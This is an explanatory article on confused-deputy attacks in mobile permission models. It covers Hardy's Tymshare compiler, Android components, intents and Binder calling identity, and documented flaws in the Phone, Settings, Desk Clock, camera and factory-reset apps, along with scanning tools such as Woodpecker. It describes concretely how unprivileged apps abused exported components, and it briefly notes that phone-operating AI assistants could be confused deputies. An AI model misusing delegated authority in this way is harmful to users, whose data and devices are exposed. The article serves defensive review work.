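# Confused-deputy attacks on mobile permission models, and what they imply for AI assistants

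## What a confused deputy is and how phones grant permissions

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a requester who lacks that authority. The requester only has to make a kind of request that the program normally accepts. On phones, the deputy is typically a preinstalled app or an operating system service, and the requester is another app to which the user has granted no permissions. AI assistants that operate a phone for their user could also be confused deputies, since they act with the user's authority and read text that other people wrote. Norm Hardy, an architect at the operating-system firm Key Logic, introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler.

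### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes events some eleven years before it was written at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory named SYSX, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy's group had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. The compiler needed its own permission to do this, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its home directory.

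The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's licence and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs, which are all checks on the file name. The compiler could refuse any name in another directory, but customers had good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote this code, and a person with legitimate access to that directory might well want output there. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. STAT also needs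 protection, but the compiler was given its licence so that it could write to STAT.

Hardy argues that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right correction was not clear. A phone manufacturer can likewise turn a harmless app into a deputy by giving it one more permission, without changing its code.

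The underlying problem is that the compiler, in Hardy's phrase, "serves two masters". It gets some of its authority from the customer who runs it and some from its licence. It should write statistics under the licence and debugging output under the customer's authority, but a request to open a file could not specify which applied. Tymshare's engineers added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose between the two. A program that had switched to the customer's authority would then fail to open BILL, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the system had kinds of authority unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file were also becoming too complicated. The last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen ANDs and ORs.

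### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler had ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro define in *Capability Myths Demolished* as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone who is allowed through. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program calls `open()` with a file name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails. Because the program never handles its authorities separately, it cannot tie each one to the purpose it was granted for.

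Keys would help, but only partly. A compiler that held one key for its own records and received another from the customer for the debugging file could use each for its proper purpose. If it instead tried every key until one worked, it would be as easy to confuse as before. Miller and colleagues therefore add the requirement that a resource's name and the authority to use it must always stay together. At Tymshare, the name came from the customer and the authority came from the licence, and the operating system combined them.

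A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises its use. (Some phone literature uses the word loosely for a permission, which is different.) In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the customer provides a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A customer without access to BILL has no capability for it, so typing its name achieves nothing, and no code has to compare names or look up rights. Miller and colleagues concede that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs.

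Android has for years had something close to capabilities, though only in one part of the platform. A mail app can pass an image viewer the address of a single attachment and the right to read it, without giving the viewer access to the rest of the mail. Google's *System Permissions*, a developer guide from the time of Android 6, calls this a "capability-style model".

### A definition in four conditions

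Hardy tells a story and does not give a formal definition. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, does. Let a privilege be a pair (o, r), meaning operation o on resource r, and let Priv(p) be the set of privileges that party p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a requester U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the requester lacks the right.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
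3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D performs o on r.

In the Tymshare case, U is the customer, D is the compiler, o is writing and r is the file BILL. The conditions don't depend on files, compilers or anyone intending harm, so they apply to phone apps without change.

Taken literally, however, the four conditions also cover behavior that the system's owner intended. Whenever a customer's run added to the statistics, it caused the compiler to write to STAT, a file the customer had no right to touch. This meets all four conditions, yet it is what Tymshare wanted. Writing to STAT differs from writing to BILL in its purpose, and Miller and colleagues place the fault in how the compiler used its access rather than in its having that access. Gallo also refines the definition by adding designation, meaning who picks the target, since the compiler picked STAT but the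 customer picked BILL.

Phones have the same ambiguity. An app without camera access may open the phone's camera app to get a picture, and the user presses the shutter. Few people would call that an attack. *Permission Re-Delegation*, the 2011 paper by Felt, Wang and colleagues that brought Hardy's problem to Android, excludes such cases by definition. It covers the version of the problem in which the deputy's authority is a permission the user granted, and says re-delegation happens when the deputy makes a protected call for a less privileged app "without user involvement". A reviewer can therefore use the four conditions to find candidates, but still has to judge whether whoever gave the deputy its authority would have agreed to this use of it.

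Colluding apps can also meet these conditions. An attacker could publish two apps, persuade the user to give the first access to contacts and the second access to the network, and have them exchange data. The privileged app would then be working for the attacker, whereas Felt and colleagues describe a deputy as neither helpful nor harmful to the system's security, because its developer has not thought about security. Fixing an honest deputy closes the hole, but the developer of a colluding app has no reason to release a fix.

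A confused-deputy attack also differs from exploiting a memory bug. An attacker who overruns a buffer makes a program behave in ways its code never provided for, whereas a confused deputy runs its code as written, so rewriting it in a memory-safe language would not fix the problem. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) lists abuse of the interfaces that other apps offer separately from exploitation of bugs in the kernel, drivers or system services. These categories can overlap, since a system service can itself be a deputy.

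### How phones separate apps and grant permissions

On Windows and Unix workstations, installing a program essentially gave it all the privileges of the person who installed it, according to Google's *Android Security Paper* (2024). Android's designers used the Linux mechanism for separating users to separate apps. Each app gets its own user ID and runs in its own process, and the kernel enforces the boundary. This arrangement is called the application sandbox. It prevents app A from reading app B's data, or from dialing the phone without permission, to use an example from the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*. However, apps that carry the same developer's signature can arrange to share a user ID, and Android then treats them as a single app for security purposes.

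An app needs a permission to do anything sensitive outside its sandbox. The developer lists the permissions the app requests in its manifest, a file that also declares the app's parts to the system. In 2011, Felt and colleagues worked with three levels of permission: normal, dangerous and signature. Mayrhofer and colleagues count five classes, and Google's *Permissions on Android* gives the current rules for most of them.

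| Class | Who grants it, and how | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system, automatically at installation | Setting the wallpaper |
| Dangerous, or run-time | The user, at installation in early Android and by a prompt since Android 6.0 | Recording audio |
| Special access | The user, by hand in the settings app | Drawing over other apps |
| Signature | The system, only to apps that share a signing certificate with the app or operating system that defines the permission | Clearing apps' user data |
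| Privileged | The manufacturer, by listing a pre-installed app in the system image | Changing secure settings |

Android has changed when users decide on permissions. Up to Android 5.1, users saw a list of dangerous permissions at installation and had to accept all of them to install the app. The only way to revoke a permission was to uninstall the app. From Android 6.0, apps written for that version or later request these permissions while running, and users can revoke them at any time. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, Google made the change after realising that users were not equipped to decide at installation. Android 10 added the option of allowing location access only while the app is in use, and Android 11 added one-time grants.

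None of this removes ambient authority. A run-time grant covers a shorter period than an install-time grant, but it still applies to the whole app and to everything the app does while the grant lasts, including work started by another app. Google's security paper likens Android's rule that the system must explicitly allow interactions between user IDs to a capability system, but the comparison doesn't extend to permissions. When an app requests the phone's location, it presents nothing to the location service. The service looks up whether the app's user ID has the permission, which is much closer to ambient authority than to a capability system.

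Privileged permissions deserve particular attention in a review because an ordinary app normally cannot obtain them, even with the user's consent. A pre-installed deputy that holds one can therefore give a requester access that no prompt would have offered. Strictly speaking, this is a confused deputy but not permission re-delegation, because the manufacturer granted the permission, not the user.

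Apple's iOS achieves a similar separation by other means. It confines every third-party app to a sandbox and controls access to features and user information through entitlements, key-value pairs in the app's digital signature that nobody can alter after signing. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* adds that system apps and daemons also use entitlements to perform privileged operations that would otherwise require running as root, the Unix account with full privileges. For resources such as location, Bluetooth or photos, the system also prompts the user and displays the developer's stated reason, according to Apple's *Protected resources*. Some features, such as controlling a home automation network, require both an entitlement (in this case, HomeKit) and the user's explicit consent, as Apple's *Entitlements* explains.

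### Components, intents and calling identity

An Android app consists of components, each of which the system can start separately. Google's *Application fundamentals* lists four types. An activity is a screen with a user interface. A service works in the background without an interface. A broadcast receiver reacts to announcements, such as a low-battery warning, even when its app is not running. A content provider manages data, such as the user's contacts, that other apps may query.

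Apps use intents to start one another's activities, services and receivers, but not to query content providers. An intent is a message object that specifies an action, often with the address of some data to act on. It may name a particular component or only describe the kind of action, in which case the system finds a component that can perform it. The sending app passes the intent to the system, which starts the component in the process of the app that owns it. If a messaging app opens the camera app's capture screen, that screen runs with the camera app's user ID and permissions. This is convenient, as Google points out, because the messaging app needs no camera code. It also means that the requested code runs with the receiver's authority, not the sender's.

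Other apps can reach only exported components. A developer controls this with an attribute in the manifest. If it is true, any app can launch the component by its class name. If it is false, only the same app, apps with the same user ID and privileged system components can launch it. If the developer leaves the attribute out, a default applies, and Google's guidance warns that this default has varied with the component type and the Android version. Content providers, for instance, were exported by default up to Android 4.1. On older versions, an activity was also exported by default if its developer declared which intents it could answer. As a result, some components in old apps are public although nobody decided that they should be. OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0373*, a test procedure for mobile apps, notes that newer versions require the developer to state a choice.

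A developer can restrict access to an exported component by requiring callers to hold a named permission. If a caller without that permission tries to use an activity or service, the system refuses with an error. If the component is a broadcast receiver, the system does not deliver the caller's message. The developer can also have the component's own code check the caller, which requires the code to know who is calling.

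Calls between Android processes go through a mechanism called Binder, and each call carries the user ID of the process that sent it, known as the calling identity. A service can get this ID with the function `getCallingUid()` and check whether it has the required permission. According to Google's *Binder* reference page, the function returns the service's own user ID if the current thread is not handling an incoming call. A service that sets a request aside and checks it later, outside the call, may therefore check its own permissions instead of the caller's and approve the request. A stricter variant of the function raises an error when the thread is not handling an incoming call.

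Binder has an equivalent of Hardy's hats for services that need to do part of a request under their own authority. After accepting the request, a service can call `clearCallingIdentity()`, which makes later permission checks on that thread apply to the service instead of the caller. A companion function restores the caller's identity afterwards. If a service clears the identity before checking permissions, it checks its own permissions instead of the caller's and, like Hardy's compiler, can use its authority for a caller that lacks it.

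Services and content providers can read the caller's user ID, but broadcast receivers are more limited. According to Google's advice on validating callers, a receiver can obtain the sender's identity only on Android 14 (API level 34) or later, and only if the sender has opted in to sharing it, which an attacker has no reason to do.

### How isolation, permissions and messages combine

Felt and colleagues identify per-app permissions and communication between apps as the necessary conditions for permission re-delegation in a system that isolates apps from each other. Without isolation, as on an old desktop, a malicious program already has all the user's access and does not need a deputy. If every app had the same permissions, a requester would gain none by going through another app. If apps could not send each other messages, the requester could not get the deputy to act. Android has all three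 features by design. Mayrhofer and colleagues count app-to-app interaction among the platform's basic rules, because it lets developers offer each other services that Google did not have to design.

Felt and colleagues illustrate the result with a text message. The user grants one app, the deputy, permission to send texts. The deputy exports a component with a `Notify` function, which sends a text when another app calls it. A second app, which lacks the permission, calls `Notify`. The deputy then requests the text from the system, which checks the deputy's permission and sends it. If the second app had made the request directly, the same check would have blocked it.

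Each check in this sequence works as its designers intended. The calling identity is accurate, but it identifies only the process that made the latest call, not the app that prompted that process to make it. Binder also carries a work source, which represents the user ID originally responsible for a call. Google warns that callers can set this value to whatever they want, so it is unsuitable for security decisions.

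So only the deputy has access to both who made the request and what it will cause. Felt and colleagues doubt that the deputy's developer will use this information, because most developers are not security experts, and when a deputy sends a text for another app, the harm falls on the user, not the deputy. An app has an exposed privilege when there is no check between an exported component and a protected function, so that apps without the permission can reach the function through it.

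## Recognising a confused deputy in the early Android cases

A reviewer can turn Gallo's four conditions into questions about a single component:

1. What authority does the component hold? It normally has every permission of the app it belongs to, including those it was not written to use.
2. Who can send it a message? This means every sender the system lets through, not only the ones the developer had in mind.
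3. What does the message control? It may only trigger a fixed action, or it may also choose a target, a duration or a whole series of commands.
4. Would the system have refused the sender if it had made the same protected call directly?

A component may be a confused deputy if it does something for a sender that the system would have refused to let the sender do directly. The reviewer still has to judge whether the component was meant to be used that way.

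### Calls and text messages

One of the first known cases was in Android's own Phone app. William Enck and colleagues described it in 2008, and Davi, Dmitrienko and colleagues described it again in *Privilege Escalation Attacks on Android* (2010). The app had permission to place calls. One of its components placed a call when another app sent it a number, and no permission protected that component. In the demonstration, a command typed at the phone's shell made Activity Manager, a system tool without permission to place calls, send the request, and the phone dialled the number. Any other app without the permission could have done the same, although the system would have stopped it from placing the call directly.

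Google fixed the flaw. Others had treated it as an example of poor app design, but Davi and colleagues argue that the fault lies in Android. The system does not require a caller to hold the permissions of the app it calls, and it leaves developers to add that check.

The later history of the Phone app supports them. Lux and Umbelino (2014), in *CVE-2013-6272 com.android.phone*, report another hole in it, which affected Android 4.1.1 to 4.4.2. A broadcast receiver handled requests from call notifications, such as calling back after a missed call. Any app could send this receiver a message that ended the current call or dialled any number, including service codes that change settings such as call forwarding. Another message opened a draft text to a chosen number, but the user still had to send it.

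The programmer had written in a comment that this receiver should be visible from outside the app but not exported. The receiver had to accept legitimate messages from Android's notification system, which runs outside the Phone app, but because it was exported, it accepted messages from any app. Lux and Umbelino point out that tools that revoke apps' permissions would not have protected the user, because the attacking app had no calling permission to revoke.

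Davi and colleagues' own attack used the Android Scripting Environment, a free app by Google developers that ran scripts in languages such as Python and Tcl. Its permissions included sending texts, placing calls, reading contacts and using the camera. It had a client program, which any app could run, and a server that carried out the client's commands. The client ran under the user ID of the app that started it, so it had only that app's permissions. The server had all the permissions of the scripting app and did not check where a command came from. A message could contain any shell command, so the sender controlled almost everything.

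The requester in this attack is a game with a memory bug. The attacker exploits the bug to take over the game, which then uses the scripting app to text a premium-rate number whenever the player saves. The player has little reason to suspect the game, because it never asked for permission to send texts. The bug affects only the game, and the scripting app, which is the deputy, runs its own code as written. Davi and colleagues note that malware could have made the same request without any bug.

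The game did need permission to access the internet, because the client reached the server through a network socket. This was a minor obstacle, since over 60% of Android apps asked for that permission at the time. The case shows that a requester can have some permissions of its own, as long as it lacks the one the deputy uses. Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*, separate confused-deputy attacks over sockets from those that use Android's own messages, because socket traffic bypasses the layer of Android that checks permissions between components. A reviewer who lists possible senders by looking only at the intents an app accepts could miss an open socket.

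The scripting app had far more authority than the Phone app's component exposed, but few people had downloaded it. Davi and colleagues report 6,185 downloads of the version they attacked, whereas the Phone app came preinstalled.

Bugiel and colleagues classify the Phone, scripting and Settings cases as confused-deputy attacks and treat collusion separately. Their example of collusion is Soundcomber, a pair of malicious apps. One records a credit card number that the user speaks during a call, and the other sends it to an attacker over the internet.

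### Settings and Desk Clock

Felt and colleagues found two further cases in apps that came with Android 2.2. When a user pressed certain buttons in the Settings app, its interface sent a message to a broadcast receiver in the same app, and the receiver turned WiFi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off. The receiver accepted these messages from any app. Android required a dangerous permission to switch any of the three directly, so it would have refused a direct attempt by an app without one.

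The message specified only which device to switch and whether to turn it on or off, and the app's own buttons produced the same message. Only a check on the sender, rather than on the message's content, could therefore have stopped the attack.

In the Desk Clock app, the problem was the content of the message. One of the app's services accepted messages from any app telling it to play an alarm. If the message gave no end time, the phone rang and vibrated indefinitely and could not go to sleep until the user killed the Desk Clock process. Requiring every alarm to have an end time would have limited the damage, even if the service had stayed open to every app.

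The alarm used two permissions. Keeping the phone awake required a dangerous permission, but vibrating it required only a normal one, which any app can have without asking the user. Although the system would have refused both calls from an app with neither permission, an attacker gains little by borrowing a permission it could easily have obtained itself. A reviewer should therefore check which permissions the sender could have obtained without the user's approval, as well as which ones it holds.

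### How common the problem was

Felt and colleagues found these flaws during a study of 872 apps. These were the 16 core apps preinstalled with Android 2.2, plus the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid apps in the Android Market, then Google's app store. They collected the Market apps in August and October 2010. They listed each app's permissions and its exported services and receivers from its manifest, then discarded any component that the manifest protected with a permission. They chose services and receivers because these can work without showing anything on the screen.

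The study counted an app as at risk if it had permissions and at least one unprotected service or receiver. 320 apps (37%) met this definition, including 11 of the 16 core apps. More apps had an unprotected receiver than an unprotected service. Among apps whose most powerful permission was in Android's "dangerous" category, 269 had an unprotected receiver and 84 had an unprotected service.

The 37% can include apps that an attacker could not exploit, because a manifest shows what authority an app holds and who can send it messages, but not what those messages control. For example, an app might have permission to read the phone's location and also export a receiver that only changes the colour of its display. It would count as at risk, even though no message could make it reveal the location.

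A manifest also omits any checks that the app's code makes while running, so Felt and colleagues searched for these separately and found them in 9% of the apps, mostly protecting content providers or in advertising libraries. In a random sample of 50 apps with exported components, only one used such a check to protect a service or receiver, so such checks are unlikely to have made many of the 320 apps safe. The count of 320 also leaves out apps that expose only activities or content providers, and some of those apps could be deputies too.

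The researchers looked for real vulnerabilities in the 11 core apps at risk. They wrote a program that searched the apps' code for paths from an exported component to a protected call, then built attacks by hand to test those paths. The attacks confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five apps (Settings, Desk Clock, Phone, Music and Launcher). These exposed 13 protected functions, of which nine required dangerous permissions and one required a permission that ordinary apps could not get. All the attacks worked in the background without showing anything on the screen, and the flaws were present on every Android 2.2 phone.

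There were probably more than 15 vulnerabilities. The program could not follow some common kinds of code, such as callbacks, and Android's documentation did not list every function that needed a permission. The researchers also tested only calls whose effects they could verify. They did not attack the other 309 apps at risk, all of which came from the Market. The result for core apps, five out of 11, is a poor guide to how many of these apps were vulnerable, since core apps may offer other apps more functions than a typical game does.

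### Accidental and intended exposure

Felt and colleagues describe three ways that permission re-delegation can happen. A developer may expose an internal function by accident. A developer may also expose a function on purpose, and an attacker may then call it in a situation the developer did not expect. Finally, a developer may try to give other apps limited use of a permission but get the limit wrong or choose one that conflicts with the system's policy.

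An app is an unintentional deputy if it exposes internal functions by accident, and an intentional deputy if its developer built it to offer functions to other apps. The Settings app seems to be an unintentional deputy, since its receiver was supposed to get messages from the app's own interface. The Phone app in Android 2.2 had a similar flaw. It turned off the alerts for an incoming call when it received a message that was supposed to come from the operating system, but other apps could send that message too.

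Enck and McDaniel warned developers about this in the month the first Android phone went on sale. Their tutorial, *Understanding Android's Security Framework* (2008), advised developers always to state in the manifest whether a component is exported. They also pointed out a weakness in their own sample app, which alerts users when a friend is nearby. No permission protected the receiver for these alerts, so any app could fake one.

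Felt and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen apps from their set by hand. Five were intentional deputies and four were unintentional ones, with one app counted as both. The four accidents differed greatly in seriousness:

- One developer had evidently copied part of the manifest from another app that had public components.
- One app accepted the location of a file from any sender and loaded the file as an update to itself. The developer seems to have expected these requests to come only from the browser.
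- One app crashed when another app opened any of its public screens.
- One app had a public screen that seemed to be of no use to any other app.

Only the app that loaded updates clearly gave a stranger control over something important. Twenty apps are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the sample suggests that many accidental exposures are harmless or merely a nuisance.

An intentional deputy can be safe. The ZXing barcode scanner, one of the 50 most popular free apps at the time, had permission to use the camera and scanned barcodes for other apps. One of these was Beer Cloud, which identified a beer from its barcode and listed nearby bars that served it. Beer Cloud had no camera permission, so the system would have refused it direct access, and ZXing would be a candidate under the four questions. However, ZXing asked the user before it used the camera, so the user knew about the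 request and could refuse it.

The Music app was also an intentional deputy, but an unsafe one. Its playback service was open to other apps, and ScrobbleDroid used it to post the songs a user had recently played to the website last.fm. Felt and colleagues successfully attacked the same service. A developer can stop exporting a receiver that only the app's own buttons need without losing anything, but closing the playback service would have broken ScrobbleDroid. The Music app's developer would have had to decide which apps could use the service and for what. To avoid relying on such decisions, Felt and colleagues proposed a change to Android called IPC Inspection, which would reduce a deputy's permissions automatically.

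### The camera flaw of 2019

Camera apps are intentional deputies, and they are normally harmless because the user presses the shutter. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Checkmarx found that an app without camera permission could make Google's Camera app take photos and record video without the user. Checkmarx's *How Attackers Could Hijack Your Android Camera to Spy on You* reports that this worked even when the phone was locked, its screen was off or the user was on a call. Samsung's camera app had the same flaw. OWASP's entry on confused-deputy attacks uses the case as its example.

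Checkmarx's technical report, *Android Camera App*, describes what the sender could control. Some intents opened the app without taking a picture. Extra fields in an intent could select the front camera, turn on the screen and set a timer of at least three seconds before a photo. These options are sensible for a person holding the phone, but the developers had apparently not considered what these options would allow when nobody was looking at it. This is the unexpected situation that Felt and colleagues describe.

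The attacking app needed the storage permission to read the photos and videos it made the camera app take, because camera apps usually saved them to the phone's shared storage. That permission covered all shared storage, and many apps that had nothing to do with photos requested it. Checkmarx demonstrated the attack with a fake weather app whose only special permission was storage. Someone operating it remotely could take photos, record both sides of a phone call and upload the results. If the user had turned on location in the camera app, the photos also contained coordinates, so the attacker could locate the phone without the location permission. A reviewer therefore has to check where a deputy's output goes and who can read it, even if the deputy returns nothing to the requester.

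Google rated the flaw as moderate nine days after receiving the report in July 2019. It raised the rating to high ten days later, after further comments from Checkmarx, and released an update to its camera app that month.

*Disclosure of 7 Android and Google Pixel Vulnerabilities*, from the security firm Oversecured, describes a different flaw in an Android camera app. The app was supposed to share the user's location with a calling app only if the caller had requested the location permission. To check this, it looked up the caller's name, which Android supplies only when the caller has opened the camera with a function that asks for a result. If an attacker used the ordinary function instead, the name came back empty, and the camera app shared the location anyway. The developer's check let unidentified callers pass, when the safe choice was to refuse them.

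## Finding and closing exposed privileges in an app or phone image

A reviewer can answer the four questions about a single component by reading its code. A phone image, meaning all the software a manufacturer installs at the factory, can hold hundreds of apps, and the route from an incoming message to a protected function may pass through many methods. Researchers have therefore automated most of the search, which has five steps:

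1. List the permissions and exported components of each app.
2. Build a call graph, which maps the methods that each method in the code can call.
3. Find the paths that lead from an exported component to a protected function.
4. Discard the paths that can never run and those on which the app properly checks the caller.
5. Try the remaining paths on a real phone.

The first four steps are static analysis, which examines code without running it. The last is dynamic analysis. Grace, Zhou and colleagues followed all five steps on eight phones in *Systematic Detection of Capability Leaks in Stock Android Smartphones* (2012), using a tool called Woodpecker for the static analysis. They call an exposed privilege a "capability leak".

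### Listing permissions and entry points

A reviewer should read the manifest in the finished app package, not the one in the developer's source code. Build tools merge in the manifests of any libraries the app uses, so the final manifest can include permissions and exported components that the app's developer never wrote. The merged manifest can still omit some broadcast receivers, because an app can register them in code while it runs.

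An app's manifest does not always show all of its permissions, because apps that share a user ID also share permissions. On the HTC Wildfire S, Grace and colleagues found a messaging app that could dial phone numbers because it shared a user ID with HTC's dialler, although its own manifest did not request permission to make calls. A reviewer who relied on that manifest would have underestimated what the app was allowed to do. The app was not a confused deputy, however, since no other app was asking it to dial.

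The search also needs a list of the functions that each permission protects. Android's documentation listed none that checked `MASTER_CLEAR`, the permission to erase a user's data with a factory reset, because only manufacturers were supposed to implement and use it. Grace and colleagues therefore had to look for such checks in Android's source code and in disassembled phone software. They limited the study to 13 permissions with high potential for abuse, such as those for recording audio, sending texts and installing apps. *PScout* (2012) describes a tool that analyses Android's source code and maps each function to the permissions it may need. That source code doesn't include a manufacturer's own functions, so someone still has to add them to the list.

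### Following the code

An app's code does not show every call that happens when the app runs. For example, an app can do slow work in the background by creating a thread and calling its `start()` method. Android then calls the thread's `run()` method, which contains the work. The app's code has no direct call from `start()` to `run()`, so a simple search would stop at `start()` and miss anything dangerous in `run()`. Woodpecker uses a file of simplified definitions that link such pairs. Grace and colleagues added similar links for message queues, timers and updates to the phone's position.

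Code also often calls a method on an object whose exact class depends on what happened earlier. Woodpecker includes every class the object could belong to, which avoids missing real paths but adds many impossible ones. For the text-sending permission alone, the tool found more than 8,000 possible paths on each phone.

Woodpecker removes impossible paths with symbolic path simulation, which tracks constraints on what each value could be instead of running the code with particular values. A state consists of a point in the code and the constraints that hold there. At the start, a stored field may have any value its type allows, because other apps can call an app's components in any order. A transfer function, δ, then computes the states that could follow a given state after one instruction. If an instruction runs only when a value is true, and an earlier one required the same value to be false,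 the constraints contradict each other and Woodpecker drops the path. The simulation continues until δ produces no new states.

A path is also harmless if the app first checks that the caller has the right permission. The check must match the protected function, since an app might check for the location permission and then send a text. Woodpecker therefore records which permission checks the caller has passed along each path, and reports an exposed privilege when the path reaches a protected function without the matching check.

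No program can determine in every case whether a path can run, so Woodpecker keeps the doubtful ones. For text messages, it still reduced the paths to two on the HTC Legend, three on the HTC EVO 4G, two on the Wildfire S and none on the other five phones. Grace and colleagues checked all seven by hand and confirmed they were real. They could not measure how many flaws the tool missed, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in those phones. Woodpecker also did not analyse native code, which developers compile directly for the phone's processor.

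### Results on eight phones

Woodpecker found exposed privileges on every phone. Grace and colleagues used a test app to confirm those on the HTC and Samsung phones, and Motorola and Google confirmed those on their own phones.

| Phone | Pre-installed apps | Permissions exposed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| HTC Legend | 125 | 6 |
| HTC EVO 4G | 160 | 8 |
| HTC Wildfire S | 144 | 4 |
| Motorola Droid | 76 | 1 |
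| Motorola Droid X | 161 | 4 |
| Samsung Epic 4G | 138 | 3 |
| Google Nexus One | 76 | 1 |
| Google Nexus S | 72 | 1 |

Across the eight phones, 11 of the 13 permissions were exposed. All eight phones shared one minor flaw, which was the only one on the two Nexus phones and the Motorola Droid. The flaw was in a text-to-speech app, which removed another app whenever it received a certain message. The name of the app to remove was hard-coded, so an attacker could delete only a language-pack installer.

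The Nexus phones ran Google's reference version of Android, and the Droid's software was close to it. Apart from the text-to-speech flaw, all the exposed privileges were on the other five phones, whose manufacturers had changed the software more. This suggests that most of the flaws came from apps that manufacturers had added or modified. Grace and colleagues caution against broad conclusions, because phones with more apps did not always have more flaws. The Droid X had 161 apps and four exposed permissions, while the Legend had 125 apps and six. Three of the eight phones also came from HTC and shared several flaws, so they are not independent evidence.

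### A factory reset and a text message

The Samsung Epic 4G had an app that asked the user to confirm a factory reset. It normally worked as follows:

1. Another system app broadcast a message called `SELECTIVE_RESET`.
2. A receiver in the reset app got the message and opened a confirmation screen.
3. The user confirmed.
4. The reset app started a service, which broadcast `SELECTIVE_RESET_DONE`.
5. The same receiver got this message and called `masterClear()`, which erased the user's data.

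An attacker could skip the first four steps by broadcasting `SELECTIVE_RESET_DONE`. The receiver accepted this message from any app and treated it as proof that the user had agreed. `masterClear()` checked for the `MASTER_CLEAR` permission, but the app calling it was Samsung's, which had that permission, while an ordinary app could not have obtained it. The receiver called `masterClear()` in a separate thread, so a search that did not link `start()` to `run()` would have missed the flaw.

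Samsung's message could trigger only one action, but on HTC's phones an attacker could also choose the details of the action. HTC had added a service to the messaging app so that its other apps could easily send texts. The service took the text and the destination number from an intent and checked that both were present, but not who had sent them. It then put the request in a message queue for another part of the service to send. Woodpecker linked the two sides of the queue and traced the destination number back to the original intent. An app with no permissions could therefore text any number, including premium numbers that charge the user and pay the attacker.

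An exposed function is a worse flaw when the caller controls its arguments, because it then allows many different attacks. If an attacker could have chosen which app the text-to-speech app removed, that minor flaw would have been serious. Most of the exposed privileges that Grace and colleagues found took arguments from the caller.

Similar flaws still occur in newer phones. CERT Polska (2025), Poland's computer emergency response team, reported that a factory-testing app on Ulefone and Krüger&Matz phones exposed a service that let any app reset the phone. The corrected app kept the same version number, so a reviewer has to check the phone's software build. Ulefone included the fix in builds released after December 2024. CERT Polska reported that the Krüger&Matz fix probably came in March 2025, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-13915* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists April.

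### What later searches catch and miss

Woodpecker looks for any path to a protected function. PCLeaks, a tool Li, Bartel and colleagues present in *Automatically Exploiting Potential Component Leaks in Android Applications*, instead follows data through an app. It reported 986 potential leaks in 185 of 2,000 apps from Google Play. In 843 of these potential leaks, an exported component took data from another app's message and sent it out of the app, for example in a text. In the other 143, which do not require a confused deputy, an app put sensitive data in a message that a malicious app could intercept.

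A companion program generated an attacking app for each leak. Li and colleagues tried 20 of these apps by hand, and 15 (75%) worked. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. Some false alarms occurred because PCLeaks, unlike Woodpecker, does not check whether the conditions along a path can all be true at once.

Some exploitable leaks in this study do not expose a privilege. One app, for example, wrote whatever it received to the phone's log, which the sender could have done itself. PCLeaks would miss a flaw like Samsung's factory reset, because no data passes from the message to `masterClear()`, and it does not analyse content providers.

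For a quicker first pass, a reviewer can use pSlip, a free tool presented at the security conference ShmooCon in *The Permission Slip Attack* (2025). It looks for suspicious features, such as exported components that can place calls and custom permissions that any app can obtain. According to the documentation in its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *pSlip*, the tool is suitable for sorting large numbers of apps and scores each finding by severity and confidence. The features it flags are only possible vulnerabilities. pSlip also writes test commands for Android's debugging shell, but the shell has permissions of its own, so a reviewer should repeat any successful test from an installed app that has none.

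A tool can estimate whether a developer meant to expose a function by grouping apps with similar store descriptions and looking for protected functions that few apps in a group expose. For example, many diallers place calls for other apps, but few erase the phone for them. The tool can then generate messages to test whether other apps can trigger the rarely exposed functions. This method would miss a mistake that most apps in a group share, and it works poorly for pre-installed apps because many have no store description.

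Most of the apps that Diallo, Diop and colleagues examined in *Security Evaluation of Android apps in budget African Mobile Devices* (2025) were not in Google Play, so that limitation applied to them. The researchers extracted 1,544 pre-installed app packages from seven cheap Infinix, itel and Tecno phones. In 249 of them (16%), they found an exported component that required no permission and whose code could reach a sensitive function. The analysis did not account for checks in the code or for impossible paths, so the 16%, like the 37% that Felt and colleagues found, is the share of apps that might be vulnerable.

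*Beyond Sensitive APIs* (Deng, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined only the content providers in 50 recent phone images from ten manufacturers, including Google, Samsung and Xiaomi. The researchers' tool, Callix, reported 819 paths by which an app with only automatically granted permissions could reach a sensitive operation. They reviewed a random sample of 492 paths and built working attacks for 468 (95%).

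A search that starts from a list of protected functions would have missed most of these paths. Only 13 of the 468 confirmed paths reached a function on the list used by FirmScope, an earlier tool for pre-installed apps. CERT Polska reported that an app-locking app on Krüger&Matz phones let any other app read the user's PIN through a content provider. Reading a database is normally harmless, and was sensitive here only because of the contents. Callix therefore uses a language model to interpret what data each operation affects.

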